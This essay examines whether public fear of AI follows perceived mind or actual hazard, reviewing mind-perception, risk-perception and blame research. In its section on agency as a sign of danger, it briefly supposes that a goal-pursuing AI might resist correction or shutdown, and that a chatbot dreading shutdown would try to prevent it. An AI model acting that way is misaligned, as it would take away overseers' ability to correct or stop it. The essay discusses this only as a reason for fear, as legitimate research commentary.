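# Does public fear of AI follow perceived mind or actual hazard?

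## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Psychologists, risk researchers and pollsters study public fear of artificial intelligence (AI), and much of their interest is in what the fear follows. It could follow hazard, the harm that AI systems cause or could cause. It could also follow perceived mind, the mental capacities that people attribute to a system, whether or not it has them.

A common suspicion is that people are more afraid of an AI that seems to think or feel than of one that quietly does damage. Consistent with this, they would fear a hypothetical chatbot that has never harmed anyone, but whose messages describe loneliness and a dread of shutdown, more than a hypothetical welfare office program that wrongly stops payments to thousands of families. The program has no name, voice or face, and most of the families do not know it exists. The suspicion is hard to test as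 stated, because "seems to think or feel" and "afraid" can each mean several things.

### Perceived mind

Most current research on perceived mind starts from a study by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They asked people to compare 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. For each of the 78 pairs of characters, the respondent marked on a five-point scale which one had more of that capacity. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

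Gray and colleagues then averaged the scores and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters. They found two groups, which they named experience and agency. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. Agency, the capacity to plan, decide and act, included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%.

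Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, put Kismet's agency at a moderate level, between that of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, and its experience near zero, at about the level of the dead woman. The experience score was this low even though respondents had read a friendly description that called Kismet "he" and mentioned gaze, facial expression and vocal babbles. Gray and colleagues reprinted the description in their *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007).

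The two dimensions correlated with different moral judgments. People thought characters higher in agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), and they would find it more painful to harm characters higher in experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). None of the survey's six personal judgments was about which character was frightening or dangerous, so the study identified what people perceive a mind to consist of but did not test whether perceiving one makes them afraid.

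Later researchers have disagreed about the number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the 2007 task made people sort beings, which may not be how they sort mental capacities. In most of their own studies, each participant judged a single character, such as a robot or a beetle, on 40 capacities. These studies all found three dimensions: body (hunger, pain), heart (guilt, pride, telling right from wrong) and mind (memory, sight, making choices). When they repeated the older comparison task, they found experience and agency again. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had every participant rate every entity on every capacity and found only one dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed one. Their samples were small groups of students,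 and they used few capacities. Their result is closer to the 2007 finding than it sounds, because experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation in 2007.

There is also some doubt about what such ratings measure. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, surveyed 500 people in Japan and found two dimensions much like the American ones, except that robots and supercomputers scored above adult humans on agency. They pointed out that people may know a robot cannot be hungry and still get a strong impression that it is when they meet one. A questionnaire measures what people know, but fear may well depend on the impression. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) also cites evidence that indirect measures of perceived mind often disagree with what people say.

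Measuring agency and experience separately is useful in a study of fear because a single score for "mind" would hide any difference in their effects. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an AI to participants as autonomous (acting on its own goals without direction), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. The sentient description raised perceived mind more than the autonomous one did, but the autonomous description raised perceived threat more.

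People attributed little mind to actual AI products when Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. The AIs' agency ratings ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, compared with 94 for an adult human. Their experience ratings ranged from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's did not differ reliably from a rock's. A researcher who compares only products on the market therefore has little variation in perceived experience to work with.

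The related term "anthropomorphism", which means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, is often used in place of "perceived mind". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat the perception of minds as the broader process and note that crediting a system with competence or agency does not imply crediting it with feelings. A chess player can think that a program plans ahead without thinking it is at all human. Freire and colleagues also distinguish anthropomorphism, which happens in the observer and which developers can only influence, from the human-like cues that developers control, such as a name, a voice or the word "I".

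### Hazard, perceived risk and fear

Hazard is harm weighted by its likelihood and severity. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be when asked to rate it. Fear is the emotional response to a threat, and surveys usually measure it by asking about worry, concern or perceived threat.

Hazard, perceived risk and fear differ in the case of the welfare program. Its hazard is high, but people who have never heard of it perceive almost no risk. Perceived risk would presumably rise if a newspaper printed the error rate. Fear might stay low even then, because a payment system doesn't make people's hearts race.

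Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, gave a general account of such gaps. In their view, people judge a danger largely by how likely its outcomes are and how bad they would be. Feelings respond to those factors differently, and also to things that do not enter the judgment, such as how immediate or vivid the danger is. Many people strongly fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but have little fear of car accidents, which are more likely.

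Feelings influence how risky people judge a hazard to be. Loewenstein and colleagues describe 1993 work by Holtgrave and Weber, who tried to predict people's risk ratings for a range of financial, health and safety hazards. A model based on probabilities and outcomes did worse than one that also included how much dread each hazard inspired. Dread, like unfamiliarity, is a quality that risk researchers routinely measure. Perceived mind could be another such quality, helping to predict perceived risk beyond what the likelihood and severity of harm can predict. Whether it does is an open question, and people who say "fear follows mind" do not all mean the same thing.

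### Three versions of the claim

In the strong version of the claim, hazard has no effect on fear once perceived mind is held fixed. Two systems that seemed equally mindless would frighten people equally, even if one steered missiles and the other sorted photographs. A single well-run study in which the missile system frightened people more would refute this version.

The moderate version is that perceived mind adds to fear beyond what hazard explains. Hazard may also matter, and may matter more. Almost any positive effect would satisfy this version, so the size of the effect matters too. Psychologists often express size as d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The moderate version would fail if the effect were negligible or negative. The effect would be negative if, for example, a warm and talkative system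 put people at ease.

In a third version of the claim, perceived mind determines which hazards people notice first. Someone might hear about the chatbot years before the welfare program, yet fear both equally after reading about them. An ordinary survey cannot detect this effect because it lists the hazards, which brings them all to respondents' attention.

### The test as an equation

The first two versions fit into one line:

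fear = a + b(mind) + c(hazard) + error

The intercept a is the fear people feel towards a system that scores zero on both perceived mind and hazard. The slope b is the change in fear when perceived mind rises by one unit and hazard stays the same, and c is the change in fear when hazard rises by one unit and perceived mind stays the same. The error term covers everything else that affects fear, such as a person's general anxiety. The moderate version requires only that b is above zero, while the strong version also requires that c is zero. Agency and experience can each have their own slope. The attention version needs a different outcome in place of fear, such as how early or how often people bring up a hazard unprompted.

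A study that leaves out hazard can find a convincing effect of perceived mind where none exists. Suppose that perceived mind has no effect on fear (b = 0), that each unit of hazard adds half a unit of fear (c = 0.5), and that hazard rises by 0.6 for each unit of perceived mind. A system one unit higher in perceived mind is then 0.6 units higher in hazard, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units of fear. A researcher who records only mind and fear would find a slope of 0.3 for perceived mind, all of it due to hazard. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the general rule that the bias equals the slope of the omitted variable times the amount that variable changes with each unit of the variable the researcher kept.

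The bias can also hide a real effect. If b is 0.3 but hazard falls by 0.6 for each unit of mind, the two cancel and perceived mind appears to have no effect. Among real systems, hazard could rise or fall with perceived mind. Ladak and colleagues' participants gave Tesla's self-driving car, which can kill somebody, more agency than Alexa or the Roomba, but they gave the most agency to Cicero, which plays a board game.

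Adding a measure of hazard to the equation removes its influence only to the extent that the measure is accurate. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrated this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise together because both rise in hot weather. When they controlled for recorded temperature in simulated data, the link vanished. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, a false link survived in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples made such errors more likely because they gave the analysis more power to detect the confounding that the ratings had failed to remove.

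To apply the same arithmetic to the example above, suppose mind and hazard each have a variance of one, and the hazard measure is as noisy as the heat ratings, with 40% of its variance reflecting real differences. Adding this measure to the equation lowers the false slope only from 0.30 to about 0.21. With a good measure, where 80% of the variance reflects real differences, the slope is still about 0.08. Estimates of the harm from AI systems are unlikely to be better than that.

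Controlling for perceived risk instead of actual hazard would be a mistake, or at least a different test. If people expect more harm from a system because it seems to have plans of its own, then perceiving a mind increases fear partly by increasing perceived risk, and holding perceived risk fixed removes some of the effect being tested.

### Varying mind and hazard separately

The better remedy is to design the study so that perceived mind and hazard are uncorrelated. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, shows that when two predictors are uncorrelated, the slope of one is the same whether or not the other is in the equation. A study of AI would need at least four systems to cover every combination of high and low mind with high and low hazard. The table gives the fear that each view predicts, using made-up slopes and a baseline of zero.

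| System | Strong version (b = 0.5, c = 0) | Moderate version (b = 0.3, c = 0.5) | Hazard only (b = 0, c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Talks of feelings, harmless | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Silent, harmful | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Talks of feelings, harmful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Comparing the two middle rows, the chatbot and the welfare program, is not enough to distinguish the three views. If people fear the welfare program more, that counts against the strong version, but the moderate version and the hazard-only view both predict it. If people fear the chatbot more, the moderate version can still fit that result with a larger b. Distinguishing the views requires the other two rows.

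Experiments can fill all four rows, because the researcher writes the descriptions and assigns them at random. Their weakness is that readers make assumptions about whatever a description omits. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling an invented country a democracy also changed where participants thought it was. Participants who read that an AI is sentient may likewise assume that it is more capable or harder to switch off, so the hazard they imagine changes too, even though the researcher changed only one word. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to think in the abstract did not help. Spelling out the background facts helped, but only for those facts and ones closely tied to them. They had more success with stories in which chance assigns the feature of interest. In an AI version, a company might ship the same program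 to all its customers, except that half of them, chosen by lottery, get a copy that talks about its feelings. Researchers can also ask participants what they assumed about the danger.

Surveys that measure perceived mind and fear in the same people lack random assignment, but they capture beliefs people already hold about products they use. They are open to every problem in the ice cream example. They also leave the direction of causation uncertain, since frightened people may be more likely to see a mind in AI.

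Comparisons of public worry with records of harm are the most direct evidence on c outside the laboratory, because they include hazard as it actually occurs. They bear on b only if someone has also measured how much mind people see in each system. Counts of news stories and legislative hearings suit the attention version, because they show which hazards came up first and how much later the others followed. But editors and legislators also pick topics for reasons unrelated to perceived mind. For example, a talking robot makes a better photograph than a payment system, whether or not people think it has a mind.

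## Theories of why a perceived mind would raise or lower fear

Perceived mind and fear could rise together for several reasons. People may attribute a mind to anything they cannot predict, and fear it for the same reason. They may think harm is worse when it is intentional. They may also feel threatened by a machine with abilities they thought only humans had. But seeing a mind in a machine could also make it easier to understand, and so less frightening. Psychologists developed most of these ideas to explain something other than fear of AI, so the evidence tends to cover only some steps of each explanation.

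### Unpredictable machines

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three influences on how much people anthropomorphize. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, for instance because a device has eyes or a voice. The second is the desire for company, which they called sociality motivation. The third, and the one most clearly connected to fear, is the desire to understand, predict and control what is going on, which they called effectance motivation.

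*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes how the desire to explain and predict a machine's behavior could lead people to see a mind in it. When a machine does something unexpected, its user wants to know why it did so and what it will do next. People know most about humans, especially themselves, so the user explains the machine in terms of wants and intentions.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested this idea. In their first study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often attributed more of a mind to them. In three further studies, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to those that behaved predictably. Brain areas associated with thinking about other minds also became more active. In another study, participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered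 some of them, chosen at random, money for predicting what it would do. Those participants anthropomorphized the robot more, so wanting to predict it was enough to make it seem more human.

Lack of control has a similar effect. Waytz describes a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which some participants moved marbles with an electromagnet and others could only watch. Those who only watched described the marbles as having intentions significantly more often than those at the controls, who rarely did.

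These studies measured perceived mind, not fear. Linking their results to fear requires assuming that unpredictable things are frightening whether or not they have minds. This is plausible, since a car whose brakes sometimes fail is frightening even if nobody thinks it fails on purpose. But if that fully explains the link, unpredictability causes both the fear and the impression of a mind, and perceiving a mind adds no further fear. A survey that did not ask about predictability would still find that fear and perceived mind are correlated. A better test would describe two systems as equally predictable but only one as having a mind.

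Harm can also lead people to perceive a mind. In experiments by Morewedge (2009), also described by Waytz, people played money games with an unknown partner. When they lost money or got an unfair share, they were more likely to conclude that the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. Similarly, a family might suspect a welfare office's program of malice only after the program stops their payments. A pollster who interviewed them then would find both fear and perceived mind, and might wrongly conclude that the perceived mind came first.

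If unpredictability is a common cause of perceived mind and fear, fear should correlate more strongly with perceived agency than with perceived experience. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, hypothesized that the need to predict something makes people focus on its agency, while the desire for company makes them focus on its experience. They also noted that people who attribute more of one usually attribute more of the other, which makes the difference hard to detect.

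### Intended harm

People judge harm to be greater when someone intended it. Ames and Fiske (2013) showed this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* by keeping the harm identical and changing the intent. In one study, 80 people read about the head of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others read that he had invested badly on purpose so that employees would work harder for future profits. The second group rated the harm to employees 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

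In another study, 55 people read about a town with a water shortage. They then saw a quick series of costs, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. People who thought nobody had intended the shortage guessed $2,753 on average. People who thought a man had deliberately diverted the river guessed $5,120, which is 79% too high. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the exaggeration persisted both when the researchers paid people for accuracy and when participants could enter punitive damages separately.

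Accounts differ on what the comparison group in the river study read. Scientific American says they read that the man had diverted the river by accident, but the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, says they read about a drought. If it was a drought, the study compared a human cause with a natural one, so intent was only part of the difference. The investment study does not have this problem because the same man lost the same money in both versions.

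Ames and Fiske think people magnify intended harms because they want to blame someone. People who want to punish somebody build a case against him, and greater damage strengthens the case. In Ames and Fiske's analysis, the desire to blame accounted for the entire effect of intent. They measured that desire more directly in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), where people who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks.

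Legal training does not seem to reduce the tendency to rate intended harms as more severe than comparable accidental ones. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a control group all showed this tendency. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated intended harms about the same as the control group did but rated accidental harms lower.

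This applies to AI only if people see the intent in the machine itself. A family that loses its welfare payments because of a computer program may instead blame officials who ignored its complaints. The harm would then seem worse to the family even though it attributed no mind to the program.

There also has to be some harm to exaggerate. In the equation fear = a + b(mind) + c(hazard), seeing intent would increase c and leave b at zero. Suppose c is 0.5 for a system that seems to intend nothing and 0.9 for one that seems to mean harm, an increase roughly as large as the one in the river study. If a is also zero, fear of a system with one unit of hazard rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but fear of a harmless system stays at zero. The effect therefore cannot explain why anyone would fear a chatbot that has never hurt anybody, unless they expect it to do so later. Ames and Fiske asked about damage that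 people had already done, so their results don't establish that people also exaggerate future harm from machines.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a broader argument about intention in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a newspaper essay he reprinted on his blog. He argued that people were not more alarmed about global warming because it had none of the four features that make human brains respond to a threat: somebody intends it, it offends moral feelings, it is immediate, and it arrives suddenly. He pointed out that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000 people.

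Gilbert's essay reports no experiment, and its comparison of anthrax with influenza does not isolate intention, because the anthrax letters of 2001 were also sudden and unfamiliar, whereas influenza returns every winter. Covid-19 later held the world's attention for months, although most people did not think anyone had aimed it at them. It was immediate and sudden, which fits the rest of Gilbert's list, but it suggests that a threat can hold attention without seeming intentional.

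Gilbert's argument is mostly about which dangers people notice, so it supports the attention version of the claim better than the other two. On his account, people can easily overlook the welfare program because nobody seems to intend the harm, though it could offend them morally once they heard about it.

### Machines as a rival group

The psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan developed intergroup threat theory to explain prejudice between groups of people. The theory distinguishes realistic threats, which are to a group's safety, resources or power, from symbolic threats, which are to its values, identity or way of life. A robot that could injure a warehouse worker or take her job is a realistic threat. A program that writes moving poetry may be a symbolic threat to people who thought only humans could write it.

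Realistic threats overlap with hazard, so people who fear a machine because of them are responding at least partly to possible harm. Symbolic threats could make fear rise with perceived mind even when hazard stays the same. People value the capacities that make humans different, and if a machine seems to share them, people may feel a loss and become hostile or afraid.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, tested the earlier steps with 350 people on a Chinese survey platform. Some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba and a robot called Spot as examples. Everyone then rated three statements about whether the line between humans and machines was blurring. Ratings averaged 5.10 out of 7 in the high-agency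 group and 4.09 in the low-agency group (d = 0.84).

This effect is large, but the manipulation behind it was very strong, raising ratings of robots' agency by more than two standard deviations. The two texts also used different products as examples, so the first group was probably thinking of more capable machines. Xu and colleagues call their measure "distinctiveness threat", but none of its three statements mentions danger or fear, so someone could agree that the line is becoming blurred and welcome it.

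The participants who read about high agency also rated agency as less essential to being human. An earlier experiment with 240 people found the same (d = 0.59 between the high and low groups). Xu and colleagues interpret this as a way of protecting human distinctiveness: if machines can plan, people decide that planning was never what made humans special. If people can dismiss the threat this easily, it may not turn into fear.

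Xu and colleagues cite research in which agency separates humans from other animals, while experience separates them from robots and objects. A machine that also seemed to feel would blur that second distinction, making the threat to human uniqueness harder to dismiss. Unlike the explanation based on unpredictability, this one gives a reason to expect perceived experience to be frightening, as do theories of the uncanny valley, the unease that nearly human machines can cause.

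### Why a mind might be reassuring

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. A person playing chess against a computer can do this without knowing anything about its code. If the person leaves a knight undefended, they can assume that the computer wants to win and will probably take it.

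Seeing a mind in something can give people a feeling of control, as it seemed to in another study from the 2010 paper by Waytz and colleagues. Participants watched short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively, then said they could understand and predict the humanized ones better. It seems that people see a mind in things they find unpredictable, and that this makes those things feel more predictable.

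If feeling in control reduces fear, then b, the effect of perceived mind on fear, is negative. A survey could easily miss this. Suppose that each unit of unpredictability adds 0.5 units of fear and 0.6 units of perceived mind, that each unit of perceived mind removes 0.2 units of fear, and that unpredictability and perceived mind both have a variance of one. A researcher who does not measure unpredictability will find that fear rises by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1 for each unit of perceived mind, even though perceived mind reduces fear.

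The weakest step in this theory is the last one, from feeling in control to being less afraid. The study did not test it, and nothing in the films was dangerous. Attributing a motive to a machine is reassuring only if the motive seems harmless. Someone convinced that a military drone hates them has a clear explanation for its behavior but will not be any calmer.

The feeling of control may also be an illusion. Waytz says nobody knows whether players who anthropomorphize a chess computer are more likely to beat it. He cites studies in which people who heard the stock market described in human terms became more confident that its trends would continue. People who feel they understand an AI product could likewise fear it less than its hazard warrants.

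Perceiving a mind in AI may also lower fear because people want company. A lonely person who sees a mind in a chatbot presumably wants to be near it. Companies that give their products human-like features hope that these features will make people trust the products.

### Charismatic threats

Even if perceived mind increases fear, people might still be less afraid of AI than they should be. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) think people are more likely to fear superintelligence too much than too little. Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses humans in every respect, and they call it a charismatic threat. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that makes people treat a leader as having superhuman powers, and Agar and Vilaça extend the word to possible causes of extinction. Their main example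 is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate change is speeding up. An extrinsic cause, such as a good film, changes how much people worry without giving them any evidence. Agar and Vilaça conjecture that some of the recent increase in worry about superintelligence is extrinsic. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one thing leaves less for others. Worry about superintelligence would then reduce worry about climate change and about duller effects of AI, such as lost jobs and the environmental harm from the electricity it uses.

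To show that people worry too much, Agar and Vilaça would need some idea of how much worry is right. They say they do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, evidence that a film made people worry more does not show that they now worry too much. Agar and Vilaça accept this point for climate change, where they think a film could bring worry closer to the right level without offering new evidence. They also thought ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more, and AI has become far more capable since they wrote in early 2025.

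The argument also requires one worry to displace another. Elke Weber wrote about an individual's limited attention. Agar and Vilaça apply her idea to all of humanity but also point out that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying among themselves. Some could specialize in AI while others kept working on the climate. Displacement is more likely where attention is scarce, such as on a legislature's calendar or a newspaper's front page.

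Charisma may also have little to do with perceived mind. Agar and Vilaça's other examples include cancer and the fungus that destroys civilization in the television series *The Last of Us*. If a fungus can be charismatic, a dramatic story may be enough to make a threat charismatic. A researcher could test whether perceived mind matters by writing two equally dramatic stories about an AI disaster, one with a scheming AI and one with a mindless malfunction, and comparing how worried readers are afterwards.

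### Agency as a sign of danger

People who worry about Skynet reply that agency is itself evidence of hazard. A mindless program with a fault keeps making the same kind of mistake until somebody fixes it, but a system that pursues a goal can look for another way when blocked, and it may have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence the control problem. Agar and Vilaça recount that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cited his own children as reasons to doubt that anyone can fully control an intelligent agent.

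The capacity to feel does not by itself enable a system to do anything, so a program that suffered without showing it would be no more dangerous than one that felt nothing. According to this reply, fear is partly accurate when it follows agency but mistaken when it follows experience. This fits the finding by Pauketat and colleagues that calling an AI autonomous raised perceived threat more than calling it sentient, although that result does not show whether participants were thinking about danger or about human uniqueness.

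The reply requires only that a system with goals be more dangerous than an otherwise similar system without them. Agency need not be the main source of hazard, since the welfare program does a great deal of damage without any goals of its own. Goals probably make powerful systems more dangerous, but they make little difference in weak ones. A robot puppy that is determined to escape can still do little harm.

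People must also be able to recognize agency, and they are not especially good at it. In the 2010 study, owners of malfunctioning computers attributed more mind to them, even though a crash is not a sign of planning.

Mistakes about which systems have agency reduce how much fear perceived agency can justify. Suppose that half of all systems have agency, and that 6% of these cause serious harm, compared with 2% of the others. If the harms are equally bad, someone who could always identify the systems with agency would be right to fear them three times as much as the others. But suppose that people notice agency in 80% of the systems that have it and wrongly see it in 40% of those that don't. Then only two thirds of the systems that seem to have agency really do. About 4.7% of the systems that seem to have agency cause serious harm, compared with 3% of the rest, so perceived agency justifies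 only about one and a half times as much fear.

Fear of an AI that seems to have feelings is harder to dismiss as simply a mistake. In humans and other animals, feelings come with motives, and an animal that feels pain tries to avoid it. Someone who hears that a chatbot dreads being shut down might reasonably infer that it would try to prevent the shutdown, which is a conclusion about its agency.

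## Ratings of AI on dread and unfamiliarity

Risk researchers have long had an explanation, unrelated to perceived mind, for why some technologies frighten people more than their death tolls warrant. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or imposed on them, and they may also be wary of hazards that are new and poorly understood. AI can seem to have most of these qualities. If they account for the fear of AI, perceived mind may add little to the explanation.

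### How the method works

The explanation comes from the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings. According to Sjöberg's *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), the method grew out of dissatisfaction with a 1969 analysis by Chauncey Starr. Starr used archival data to compare the risks and benefits of various activities, and concluded that people accept more risk for the same benefit when an activity is voluntary. His categories were awkward, and in Sjöberg's example, sailing one's own boat counts as voluntary and taking a car ferry as involuntary, although nobody forces passengers onto a ferry.

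In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, for their judgments of 30 activities and technologies. *Rating the Risks*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes how League members, students, members of a businesspeople's service club and experts rated the risk of 30 such items. They put the items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that something 20 times as risky got 200. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest. The service club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the club members did.

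The researchers then compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates very closely, but the other groups' ratings did so only moderately. Four factors together predicted the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly: how much dread a hazard inspired, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and people's own estimates of the deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

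Participants rated each hazard on nine qualities, including dread and lethality. Many of these ratings were correlated. For instance, people usually thought that voluntary risks were also well known and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such correlations, and found that two were enough.

One dimension, dread risk, groups hazards that people consider uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. The other, unknown risk, groups hazards that are new, hard to observe, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In 1987 Slovic published a larger map of 81 hazards based on 18 qualities. In that map, dread risk also included danger to future generations and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Dread risk was the more important dimension. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it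 was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

Suppose people rate four hazards from 1 to 7 on six qualities. For each hazard, the average of the first three ratings is its dread score, and the average of the other three is its unknown score. These two scores determine the hazard's place on the map.

| Hazard | Uncontrollable | Involuntary | Fatal | Dread risk | New | Unknown to those exposed | Delayed | Unknown risk |
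|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Food preservatives | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Nuclear power | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Welfare payment program | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The welfare program ends up close to nuclear power, although none of the six qualities concerns a mind. A chatbot that people choose to open would score much lower on "involuntary". If it scored 1 instead of the program's 7, and its other two dread ratings were the same, its dread score would be 3 instead of 5. The silent program could therefore easily score higher on dread than the chatbot, at least among people who have heard of the program.

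### Where AI falls

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) collected the most recent ratings that include AI for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025, they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology (IT). Participants rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, first for overall risk and then on nine qualities. The dread score combined five of these qualities: how uncontrollable the effects were, how many people were exposed, and how terrifying, fatal and involuntary the hazard was. The unknown score combined the other four: how delayed the effects were, how new the hazard was, how unknown it was to workers, and how unknown it was to experts.

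| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was the least familiar hazard, scoring more than a standard deviation above the next one on unknown risk. But it ranked only fourth on dread, and participants thought it less risky than everything except browsing the internet. They also disagreed more about its overall risk than about that of any other hazard.

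Participants who gave generative AI higher dread scores also tended to rate it riskier (a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards), but how unfamiliar they found it (their unknown score) had almost no relation to their risk ratings (−0.05). Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, had concluded from several decades of research that novelty matters little to perceived risk.

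The low risk rating for generative AI is hard to interpret because the seven hazards are different kinds of thing. The four with the highest risk ratings, credential theft, identity theft, malware and phishing, are crimes or tools for committing them. Generative AI is a technology with many uses, and participants read a definition that gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. People rating ChatGPT may think of the email it helped them write as well as any damage, which is all they think of when rating malware. Criminals also mean to do harm, which could raise the ratings of those four hazards for the reason Ames and Fiske gave. Comparing phishing by people with phishing by AI would avoid this problem.

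It is also unclear whose risk the participants had in mind. Sjöberg reports that people usually rate a risk as smaller for themselves than for others, and that they seem to rate the risk to others when a question does not specify whose risk it means. Swedes in his 1999 survey saw the risks of information technology mainly as risks to other people. The Italian workers likewise thought they were less exposed to cyber threats than others of their age and expertise. Someone can believe that AI is risky for the public without fearing it.

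A far larger set of ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear power. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), 1,506 people rated how risky or safe each item was, and a separate group of 2,360 rated the items on nine qualities. Using separate groups avoids a common problem: an anxious person may rate both dread and risk high, which makes the two look more closely related than they are.

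The nine qualities predicted 82% of the variation in average risk ratings, but the two-axis map did not fit the data well. A single dimension accounted for most of the differences among hazards, and newness and being unknown to the people exposed were related to it at least as strongly as to the second dimension. Describing AI as moderately dreaded but very unfamiliar, as the Italian results suggest, may therefore imply that dread and unfamiliarity are more separate than they are across hazards in general.

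Hussain and colleagues finished collecting data on October 10, 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT, so most of their participants had probably never had a conversation with an AI that could answer at length. Even the Italian ratings date from early in the spread of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own and may seem less controllable than a program that only writes text. A single rating of "generative AI" also can't represent every use of the technology, which is why Brauner and colleagues asked about 71 separate scenarios.

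### Separating dread from hazard

A hazard can be both dreaded and very dangerous, so a high dread score does not show that people are more afraid than they should be. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, tried to separate dread from actual danger in an experiment with 1,226 Americans. Each participant built a mix of power sources for 2050 that would halve carbon dioxide emissions. Half of the participants saw the names of the sources, such as solar, coal and nuclear, while the rest saw only each source's risks and emissions.

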